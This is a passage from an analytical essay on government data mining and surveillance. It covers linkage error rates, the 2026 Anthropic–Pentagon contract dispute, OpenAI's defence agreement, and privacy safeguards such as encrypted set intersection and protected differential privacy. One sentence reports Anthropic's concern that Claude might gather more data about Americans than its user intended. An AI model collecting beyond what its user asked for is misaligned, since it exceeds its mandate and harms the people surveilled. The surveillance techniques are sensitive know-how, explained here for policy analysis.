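Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is on the list. Of those accounts, the system links a share r to the right person and a share m to the wrong one. Of the accounts whose owner is not on the list, it links a share w to somebody. This is the earlier base-rate calculation with m as an additional kind of error.

The team reported that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system would find about 9 percent of the matches while keeping 90 percent of its answers correct. With π at 0.0001 and r at 0.09, this requires w, the rate of wrong links among accounts without a match, to be at most about one in a million. The researchers tested only about 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure a rate that low, so the system must have made no wrong links among them at its strictest setting. But a test of 5,000 accounts could also produce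 no errors if the true rate were as high as 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a search of 10 million accounts, 1,000 of them with a match, would produce 90 correct links and about 6,000 false ones. The team warned that its estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

Language models also sometimes make claims that their sources do not support. An auditor can trace a wrong birth date to one database field, but a false sentence in a fluent profile is harder to spot, especially if a later search uses the profile as a source. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes than the ones in these experiments, but an agency would need to measure the error rate on its own records.

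Identifying who wrote something does not reveal what the writer intends. At the base rate in the earlier example, a million Americans would include about five plotters, and making their messages cheaper to read would not change that number. Text could still help find the plotters if it gave evidence that other records lack, such as a message about explosives from someone whose purchases had already looked odd. A later pass in Jensen and colleagues' design could use such evidence. But if one model writes a profile and then scores it, a mistake in the profile becomes a mistake in the score. None of these experiments tested whether a model can pick out people who are planning a crime.

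Companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify anonymous people, and the model refused to work on some of the scientists' interviews. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals will be enough, because much of the work looks like ordinary summarising and searching. Companies can also restrict by contract what customers do with their models, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such a restriction in early 2026.

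### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

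The argument about surveillance was largely about data that agencies can buy without a warrant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the government may lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, but argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

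The talks failed the next day. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic would let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude to collect and analyse unclassified commercial data on Americans in bulk. Amodei wrote in a memo to staff, quoted by The Decoder, that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data".

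Amodei is not a neutral witness. DW reported that a spokesman for the department, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in using AI for mass surveillance. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, also thought such a plan unlikely, given the restrictions in US law (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026). But Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the department, defended its use of bought data. He told Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet, and asked why he could not. Both sides may have been telling the truth if the department does not count analysing bought data as surveillance.

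Michael's main argument, as he told Breaking Defense (2026), was that it was "not democratic" for one company to set policies beyond what Congress had passed. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president or a senator but not Anthropic's executives, and a company with a veto over lawful operations might block ones that most people support. But a company that declines to sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy from someone else. A standard of "all lawful uses" also gives Americans the least protection where Congress has not yet made a rule, and Congress has made very few rules about bought data.

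President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries. In August the California court ruled that these measures unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. In late November Anthropic was still waiting to hear whether the full court would reconsider (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

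### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the announcement about Anthropic, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made its own deal with the department, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording left room to argue that openly sold information is not private. After criticism, the two sides added a clause on March 2 that bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The department also agreed that this rules out deliberate tracking using commercially acquired personal data. The NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies cannot use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

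As written, the amendment forbids roughly what the Pentagon had reportedly asked Anthropic to allow. Critics at Tech Policy Press and EFF have focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Suppose the department buys a month of phone location data to look for foreign agents near its bases, and most of the phones belong to Americans. A model would have to examine the data from all the phones to find the few that matter. The department could say it was not deliberately monitoring Americans, much as the NSA calls its collection of Amina's emails to her cousin incidental. It is unclear from the published clauses whether that would break the agreement.

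OpenAI has better means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its restrictions and could not see directly how the department used Claude. OpenAI runs its models on cloud servers with its own safety software and keeps staff with security clearances involved, which it says lets it verify independently that the department respects the limits. It can also end the contract if the department breaks it. But this arrangement relies on a supplier to enforce limits on a very large customer, and few outsiders could check the results when the work is classified.

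The agreement does not cover agencies outside the Defense Department, including those that investigate Americans most often. In March 2026 Senator Wyden asked Anthropic and three of its rivals whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyse purchased location and browsing data. In his letter he named the IRS, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection among the agencies that have bought such data.

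## Which safeguards can be built into data-mining systems?

A supplier can limit how a government uses its software, as OpenAI has tried to do by contract. Computer scientists and official committees have proposed other safeguards since the 1980s, from bans to encryption that hides bystanders' records from the police.

### Clarke's rules for each technique

In 1988 Clarke wanted governments to consider dataveillance techniques, such as matching and profiling, one at a time, first deciding whether to permit each. If they permitted a technique, they would specify when it could be used and how to judge each proposal, write a code of practice, and set up controls to make sure the safeguards worked.

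Governments rarely refused a technique outright. The US Privacy Act of 1974 let agencies share records for a "routine use", and they stretched that phrase to cover the efficient running of the whole federal government. Clarke reported that the White House budget office rejected no matching programmes in the Act's first five years. The EU's recent ban on predicting crime solely from a profile is close to the outright refusal he had in mind. Such a ban costs little to run, but it leaves unsolved any crimes the technique would have solved. Nobody can estimate that loss if the ban comes before any test, as it did with Total Information Awareness.

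Clarke also wanted to keep personal data dispersed. He argued that keeping files in separate agencies was sensible administration rather than waste, and that dispersing information disperses power. He liked a design by the cryptographer David Chaum in which a smart card gives its owner a different "digital pseudonym" for each organisation. Janet Pike might be 4471 to her bank and 9020 to her clinic, and neither could link its records to the other's without her consent. This would prevent the harm that Solove calls aggregation, and the program that confused her with a forger would have had no names to compare.

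Dispersing records also breaks links that investigators need. Hesse justified its police platform by pointing to the neo-Nazi murders that police in several German states failed to connect. A detective with a warrant would need some way to link one person's pseudonyms, and whoever controlled it could link everyone's. Austria has tried a version of dispersal, giving each branch of its administration a different number for the same citizen. The United States moved in the opposite direction in 2025 with an order to remove "information silos".

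In a later briefing, *Mass Surveillance*, Clarke (2011) added that any mass surveillance should be "intentionally forgetful", so that agencies destroy data as soon as they find it does not serve its specific purpose. This limits function creep, because nobody can reuse a deleted record. The EU's highest court imposed a milder version of this rule when it cut the storage of ordinary air passengers' records to six months. Deletion can also hamper investigations of past events. Detectives found Okello Chatrie because Google had kept weeks-old location records of people who were under no suspicion at the time.

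### Selective revelation

Under Total Information Awareness, researchers proposed "selective revelation", in which software would search everybody's records but hide from the analyst whose records they were. The National Research Council describes the design in an appendix to its 2008 report. The analyst sends a question through a security barrier that separates analysts from the private data, software runs it on the real records, and only a summary without identifying details comes back.

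Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) won a 42-month, $3.5 million contract to work on such safeguards, according to InternetNews' *DARPA Funds TIA Privacy Study*. Its "privacy appliance" would block questions so narrow that the answer pointed to one person, give names only to authorised users and keep a permanent record of every question. Someone independent of the government would operate it. InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering* reported that, in theory, officials would need the equivalent of a search warrant to see names.

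In the earlier example of 1,000 plotters among 200 million adults, the first pass flagged 900 plotters and about 2 million innocent people. Without such a barrier, the agency would receive all those names. With one, the software could run the second and third passes on hidden records. If the passes made independent errors, 929 people would remain, 729 of them plotters, and a judge could reasonably agree to unmask them. If the errors overlapped as they did for the medical volunteers, the list would contain 741 innocent people for each plotter, and the judge should refuse. The judge could thus reject a bad model before it exposed anyone, provided that somebody could measure its errors.

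The National Research Council found that the designers had left the hardest problems unsolved. They planned to use k-anonymity, which groups people so that each answer describes at least *k* of them. They gave few details of how this would work, and nobody had studied what an analyst could do with such answers. Answers that identify nobody separately can also identify someone when combined. Suppose an airline reveals only that a suspicious ticket belongs to one of five men in their forties in a certain postcode, and a bank reveals that a suspicious payment by the same customer came from one of the postcode's five dentists. If only one of those dentists is a man in his forties, the analyst can identify him.

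No prototype of the privacy appliance had reached the public by 2008. PARC's work on it ended when Congress cut off Total Information Awareness in 2003. The Council noted that later systems, such as a multistate police database called MATRIX, were still described as protected by selective revelation, although no research programme supported it.

In *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance*, Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a version without the judge. Her software starts with anonymous data and automatically makes them more identifiable as the evidence grows. According to *Medical Informatics*, a page on her website, she demonstrated it on a real system that watched for bioterrorism. The method suits disease because doctors can confirm an outbreak with laboratory tests, and a false alarm usually does a patient little harm. No laboratory test can confirm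 a plot, and a wrongly named suspect may suffer far more. Without a judge, nobody can refuse to identify a person when the evidence meets the program's threshold but makes no sense.

### The 2004 proposal for court approval

The outcry over Total Information Awareness led Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to appoint the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee in February 2003. Its members were private citizens from both parties, chaired by Newton Minow, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission. In June 2004 they agreed unanimously that the United States should use data mining against terrorism, and they set conditions for its use.

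John Marsh, a member who had been secretary of the army, explained the conditions at a House Judiciary Committee hearing that August. His committee had found that data mining was common across the government, and a congressional audit counted 122 projects that used or would use personal information. The law that applied to them was patchy and depended on such things as whether a person was an American, where the search took place and whether a company already held the data.

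Under the proposal, the head of an agency would have to sign a written finding before any data mining of personal information. The finding would explain why less intrusive methods would not be enough and what would happen to the people the search identified. It would confirm that the system worked, that its rate of false positives was acceptable given those consequences, and that there was a procedure for correcting mistakes. Whenever practicable, the search would use data without names. To use identifiable data on Americans, the agency would also need a court's approval. The committee suggested the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which could approve one search or a whole programme, and could give its approval afterwards in an emergency.

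Congress never enacted the court requirement, but the NSA's phone programme in effect tested the looser option of approving a programme as a whole. The same court kept renewing its approval for more than two years without learning of the agency's largely unvetted alert list. Approval of each search, which President Obama ordered in 2014, is a much stronger check because the judge sees the grounds for suspicion. It takes more of the court's time, though the NSA started its searches from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012.

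The written finding may be the more useful half of the proposal. It would take an agency a few weeks' work, and the head of the Border Patrol would have had to state in it how often a flagged car carries contraband.

### Finding the bank robbers without seeing the bystanders

In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men, nicknamed the High Country Bandits, who were robbing rural banks. A witness had seen one of them use a mobile phone. According to Lux (2020), in *Privacy in the Dumps*, the FBI obtained tower records for the times and places of four robberies. They listed about 150,000 phone numbers, and only the two robbers' numbers appeared at all four. (Other accounts say three banks and one phone.)

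The method worked, but the FBI also received the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders. Outsiders don't know whether it kept them, shared them or used them for anything else. *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?*, an essay in HuffPost, objected that even with a strict deletion policy, Americans would have to trust every agent to follow it.

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to find the robbers' numbers without showing anyone the others. Several agencies take part, for example the FBI, a court office and an inspector general, and the method uses two kinds of encryption. One kind, called ElGamal, mixes in random padding, so the same phone number looks different every time someone encrypts it and nobody can tell that two records match. The other, called Pohlig-Hellman, has no padding. The same number always comes out the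 same, so anyone can spot a match without knowing whose phone it is. The agencies convert every record from the padded kind to the unpadded kind without decrypting it on the way:

1. The records from each tower sit in a store, encrypted with the public keys of all the agencies, so no agency can read them alone.
2. The first agency removes its own layer of padded encryption, adds a layer of unpadded encryption with a temporary key, and passes the records on. Each of the other agencies does the same.
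3. The agencies compare the lists and count the records that appear in all of them.
4. If the count is reasonable, each agency removes its temporary layer from the matching records only, and the phone numbers appear. If the count is far too high, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant.

A toy version with two agencies shows the arithmetic. Phone numbers run from 1 to 22, and after every calculation the agencies keep only the remainder on division by 23. (To divide by a number, they multiply by whatever turns it into 1. Since 18 × 9 leaves a remainder of 1, dividing by 18 means multiplying by 9.) The store holds phone number *m* as a pair:

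(g^r, m × h^r)

Here *g* is a public number, *r* is a fresh random number for each record, and *h* is *g* raised to the sum of the agencies' private keys. Each agency divides the second half of the pair by the first half raised to its private key, which removes its share of the padding. It then raises both halves to its temporary key. After the last agency has done this, the second half is *m* raised to the product of the temporary keys and no longer depends on *r*.

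Let *g* be 5, the private keys 4 and 6, and the temporary keys 3 and 5. Phone 7 was near all three banks. The store holds it as (10, 20) in the first bank's list, using *r* = 3, and as (2, 15) in the second bank's list, using *r* = 2. The two pairs look unrelated. The first agency turns these pairs into (11, 5) and (8, 20), and the second agency turns both results into 14.

| Bank | Phones near its tower | What the agencies see after conversion |
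|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 7, 11 | 16, 19, 14, 10 |
| Second | 3, 7, 10, 13 | 12, 14, 5, 18 |
| Third | 5, 7, 13 | 19, 14, 18 |

Only 14 appears in all three lists, so the agencies undo their temporary keys for that record and get back phone 7. They also learn that somebody was near the first and third banks (19) and somebody was near the second and third (18), but not who. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody could work backwards by trying every possibility, as one could here.

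Protecting privacy this way takes little computing time. The 2014 software took 116 minutes on three computers to process 150,000 records, the number in the FBI's case. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) reported in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* that a faster version took 10.5 minutes. These were laboratory tests, and no police force is publicly known to have adopted the method.

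They also extended it to contact chaining, the NSA's technique of following calls outward from a suspect. If each phone has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 phones, and the system could collect these in encrypted form in under two minutes. The agencies would compare the encrypted set with another, such as the phones near a bombing, and decrypt only the phones that appear in both. Nobody could browse the rest, whereas NSA analysts could browse their "corporate store" of earlier search results. A chain still needs limits, because if the suspect calls a popular pizza restaurant, everyone else who called it is two steps away.

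The protocol protects bystanders from exposure and from later reuse of their numbers, but it cannot prevent an innocent match. A courier who serves all the banks would be in every list, so detectives still have to check the result as they would any lead. The protocol also misses robbers who leave their phones at home or change them. The agencies have to agree on which lists they compare, because otherwise an official could slip in a "list" that held only one woman's number and learn whether she had been near the tower. If all the agencies colluded, they could decrypt everything, so three offices that answer to the same minister would give much weaker protection than three independent ones.

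The designers' openness principle requires any procedure that uses private information about people who are not under suspicion to be public and unclassified, in laws that citizens can read and challenge. Investigators may keep the details of a case secret but not the procedure. The NSA's phone programme would have failed this test because it was secret until Snowden disclosed it.

### Noise that protects the people around a suspect

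Encrypted intersection works when investigators know several places or groups to compare. Often they know only one suspect and want to find that suspect's associates. In such cases, the arrests themselves can expose innocent people. If police arrest two men who have never met but share one friend, a neighbour may guess that the police traced one from the other through that friend.

Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, designed a search that limits what outsiders can learn this way. It builds on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation would be almost as likely whatever any one person's data had been. Let *G* be a network of people and their contacts. Let *G′* be the same network with one person's contacts changed in any way at all. An algorithm *A* is differentially private if, for every such pair of networks and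 every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues call e^ε the risk multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.16, if a woman would have a 1 percent chance of losing her job over the search without any contacts, her real contacts can raise that chance to at most 1.16 percent.

Ordinary differential privacy protects everyone, including terrorists, which would make a search for them useless. Kearns and colleagues therefore propose protected differential privacy, which divides the population into targets and protected people. *G* and *G′* must contain the same targets and may differ only in the contacts of one protected person. The result can depend to any degree on contacts between two targets.

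Their algorithm starts from one known target and can make a limited number of investigations, each of which reveals whether a person is a target. It alternates between two stages. In the first, it investigates everyone in contact with the targets already found, starting with those who have the most contacts in common with them, until it has investigated every contact of every target in the cell, a group of targets linked to one another. This stage needs no noise because it always ends with the same complete cell, whoever a protected person's contacts are.

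In the second stage, the algorithm looks for a new cell by scoring each person not yet investigated. In the tests, the score was the number of contacts a person shared with known targets. Here a protected person can affect the result, because someone who knows both a known target and an unknown one raises the unknown target's score. The algorithm therefore adds a random number to every score and investigates people in the order of the noisy scores until it finds a target. The amount of noise depends on how much one protected person could change a target's score, which in this case is one point.

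The privacy loss grows only with the number of cells, not with the number of people the police investigate. If each search for a new cell adds a loss of ε, finding *k* cells adds (*k* − 1) × ε. The tests used enough noise to make ε equal to 0.05.

| Cells found | Total ε | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.16 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 1.92 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 2.72 |

Kearns and colleagues tested the search on two real networks, one of 235,710 film actors linked by shared films and one of 956,043 scientists linked by joint papers. Neither network contains terrorists, so they used a random process to spread "target" status through each. They ran the private search 200 times for each pattern of targets and compared it with the same search without noise.

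When most targets belonged to one large cell, the private search found almost as many as the ordinary one, and its risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17. When there were several cells of fairly similar size, the private search lagged slightly behind. Both searches did worst when the targets were scattered in small cells, using most of their budget on innocent people and finding few targets. The multiplier stayed below 2 throughout. The scattered case is probably the most realistic for terrorism, since plotters often work in small groups.

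The guarantee limits only what an outsider can infer about a protected person's contacts from the list of targets found. The agency still holds the whole network, which is what critics of bulk collection object to, and it still investigates many protected people. The guarantee also does not hide whether a person is a target. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could fully satisfy the definition by investigating everyone in the country, because the result would then not depend on anyone's contacts, but they reject this as impractical and probably indefensible. No police or intelligence agency is known to use the method.

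### Logs and the people who read them

Agencies have tried audit logs more than any other safeguard. The logs record who searched for what, and are meant to deter and catch insiders such as the officers who used plate readers to follow former girlfriends. The 2004 committee wanted the logs to be permanent and tamper-resistant, but they do little unless someone checks them.

The best evidence of what serious auditing does comes from the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer now both check every search for an American after it is made, in addition to the advance approval that a 2024 law requires. In the year after the law took effect, 98.66 percent of the searches they checked had followed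 the rules.

A change to the software apparently reduced searches more than any audit did. Until the summer of 2021, an FBI agent who searched several databases at once also searched the Section 702 messages unless the agent remembered to exclude them. The FBI then reversed the default, so that agents had to choose to include them. Searches for Americans fell 93 percent, from 3,171,012 in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second. Other causes may have contributed, because a few very large batch searches can inflate a half-year total. Still, the change cost almost nothing, and agents could run any search they could run before.

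Auditing also has drawbacks. Justice Department officials suggested to the Board's staff that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline for small mistakes were discouraging agents from running proper searches. There were also anecdotal reports that some agents read through the messages by hand instead, which is slower and could mean reading more of them. Nobody has measured how many useful searches the FBI missed as a result.

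The compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as searches for Americans, so it would miss any that agents made through something like the uncounted filter. Even a complete audit of a log misses activity that the system didn't record.

### Reports to Congress and the Oversight Board

Logs can be used to check individual searches, but Congress also needs to know which programmes exist. The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 requires each federal agency that engages in data mining to report on it to Congress every year. The report must cover the technology, the sources of data, how well the programme works and how it affects privacy. The report must be public, apart from any classified annex.

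The law defines data mining as a pattern-based search for signs of terrorism or crime, and excludes subject-based searches. The NSA's phone programme held the records of millions of people, but it fell outside this definition because each search began with a particular number. The Border Patrol's search for cars with unusual routes appears to fall within it. The required reports cost little, but agencies write them about their own programmes, and the law sets no penalty for leaving a programme out or calling it something else. The National Research Council went considerably further in 2008 by calling for independent oversight, a remedy for people whom a programme wrongly harmed, and legal limits on how agencies use data as well as on how they collect it.

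Independent overseers can look for what agencies leave out. The 9/11 Commission unanimously proposed a central board to protect civil liberties in counterterrorism. Two commissioners, Lee Hamilton and Slade Gorton, told a House hearing in 2004 that the government should have to prove that a new power would materially improve security and that someone would supervise it adequately. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that year and made it an independent agency in 2007. Members of one party can hold no more than three of its five seats, and it needs three members for a quorum.

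The Board's 2014 report on the phone records shows what such a body can do. It checked the claim of 54 disrupted plots against classified files, and two members published their disagreements with the majority, so readers could judge the government's best arguments as well as its critics'.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the removed members sued, and in May 2025 a district judge ruled their removal unlawful, but the Board's April 2026 report still lists Williams alone. The Board had approved the project in December 2024, when it had a quorum, but the report came from the staff and no quorum voted on it.

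The staff still had access to classified material and published useful figures, including some that embarrassed the FBI. They also concluded that the country is safer with Section 702 than without it, and they may be right. But Williams had no fellow members who could dissent, so a reader cannot tell which conclusions would have survived an argument. The report also relies on the Justice Department's word that it is keeping the previous administration's promise to apply narrowly the 2024 law's wider definition of which companies must help with surveillance. This safeguard is weakest under a president who wants fewer checks, because the president can remove the members it depends on.

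### Can a safeguard make a bad system respectable?

Some critics think work on safeguards does harm, because it makes people accept systems that should not exist. When PARC was designing its privacy appliance, Cameron Sturdevant argued in eWeek's *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* (2003) that the device would make "fishing expeditions" easier and technology managers should vehemently oppose it. Clarke had a similar worry about the American privacy laws of the 1970s, and cited the sociologist James Rule, who thought the official commission behind much of that debate had aimed to make surveillance as acceptable to the public as possible while it expanded. Rule concluded that at some point even the most humane system becomes too dangerous to allow.

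In eWeek's *Privacy Appliance Is OK*, PARC replied that it was studying how to protect people if the government gained access to private databases, a decision that was not PARC's to make. Segal et al. disagreed with colleagues who opposed all surveillance. They argued that police and intelligence agencies will always be active on communication networks, so engineers should build systems that hold them to account. Taipale called the end of Total Information Awareness a likely "pyrrhic victory" because similar projects continued in agencies that outsiders could not easily review. The National Research Council agreed that Congress had pushed the work out of public view and cut off the privacy research. Marsh also regretted the loss of that research.

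Whether the critics or the engineers are right in a given case depends largely on what would happen if people refused the system, and refusal has had mixed results. Congress blocked the national data center, but agencies later linked their files without one. Total Information Awareness survived in part at the NSA. But the Dutch government gave up SyRI after a court ruled against it, and the sheriff of Pasco County promised never to run a similar programme again. Refusal seems to work better against a system that its targets can see and challenge than against a secret one, though the safeguards on a secret system are also hard to check.

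The critics are also right that a good safeguard makes searches easier to carry out and to justify politically. A force that can compare tower records in ten minutes, without seeing a single bystander's number, might run the comparison for shoplifting as well as armed robbery. The protocol also protects only people whom the search does not target. If it can find the phone present at three bank robberies, it can just as accurately find every phone present at three demonstrations. To prevent such uses, Segal and colleagues rely on public laws, warrants and agencies that are willing to delete their keys.
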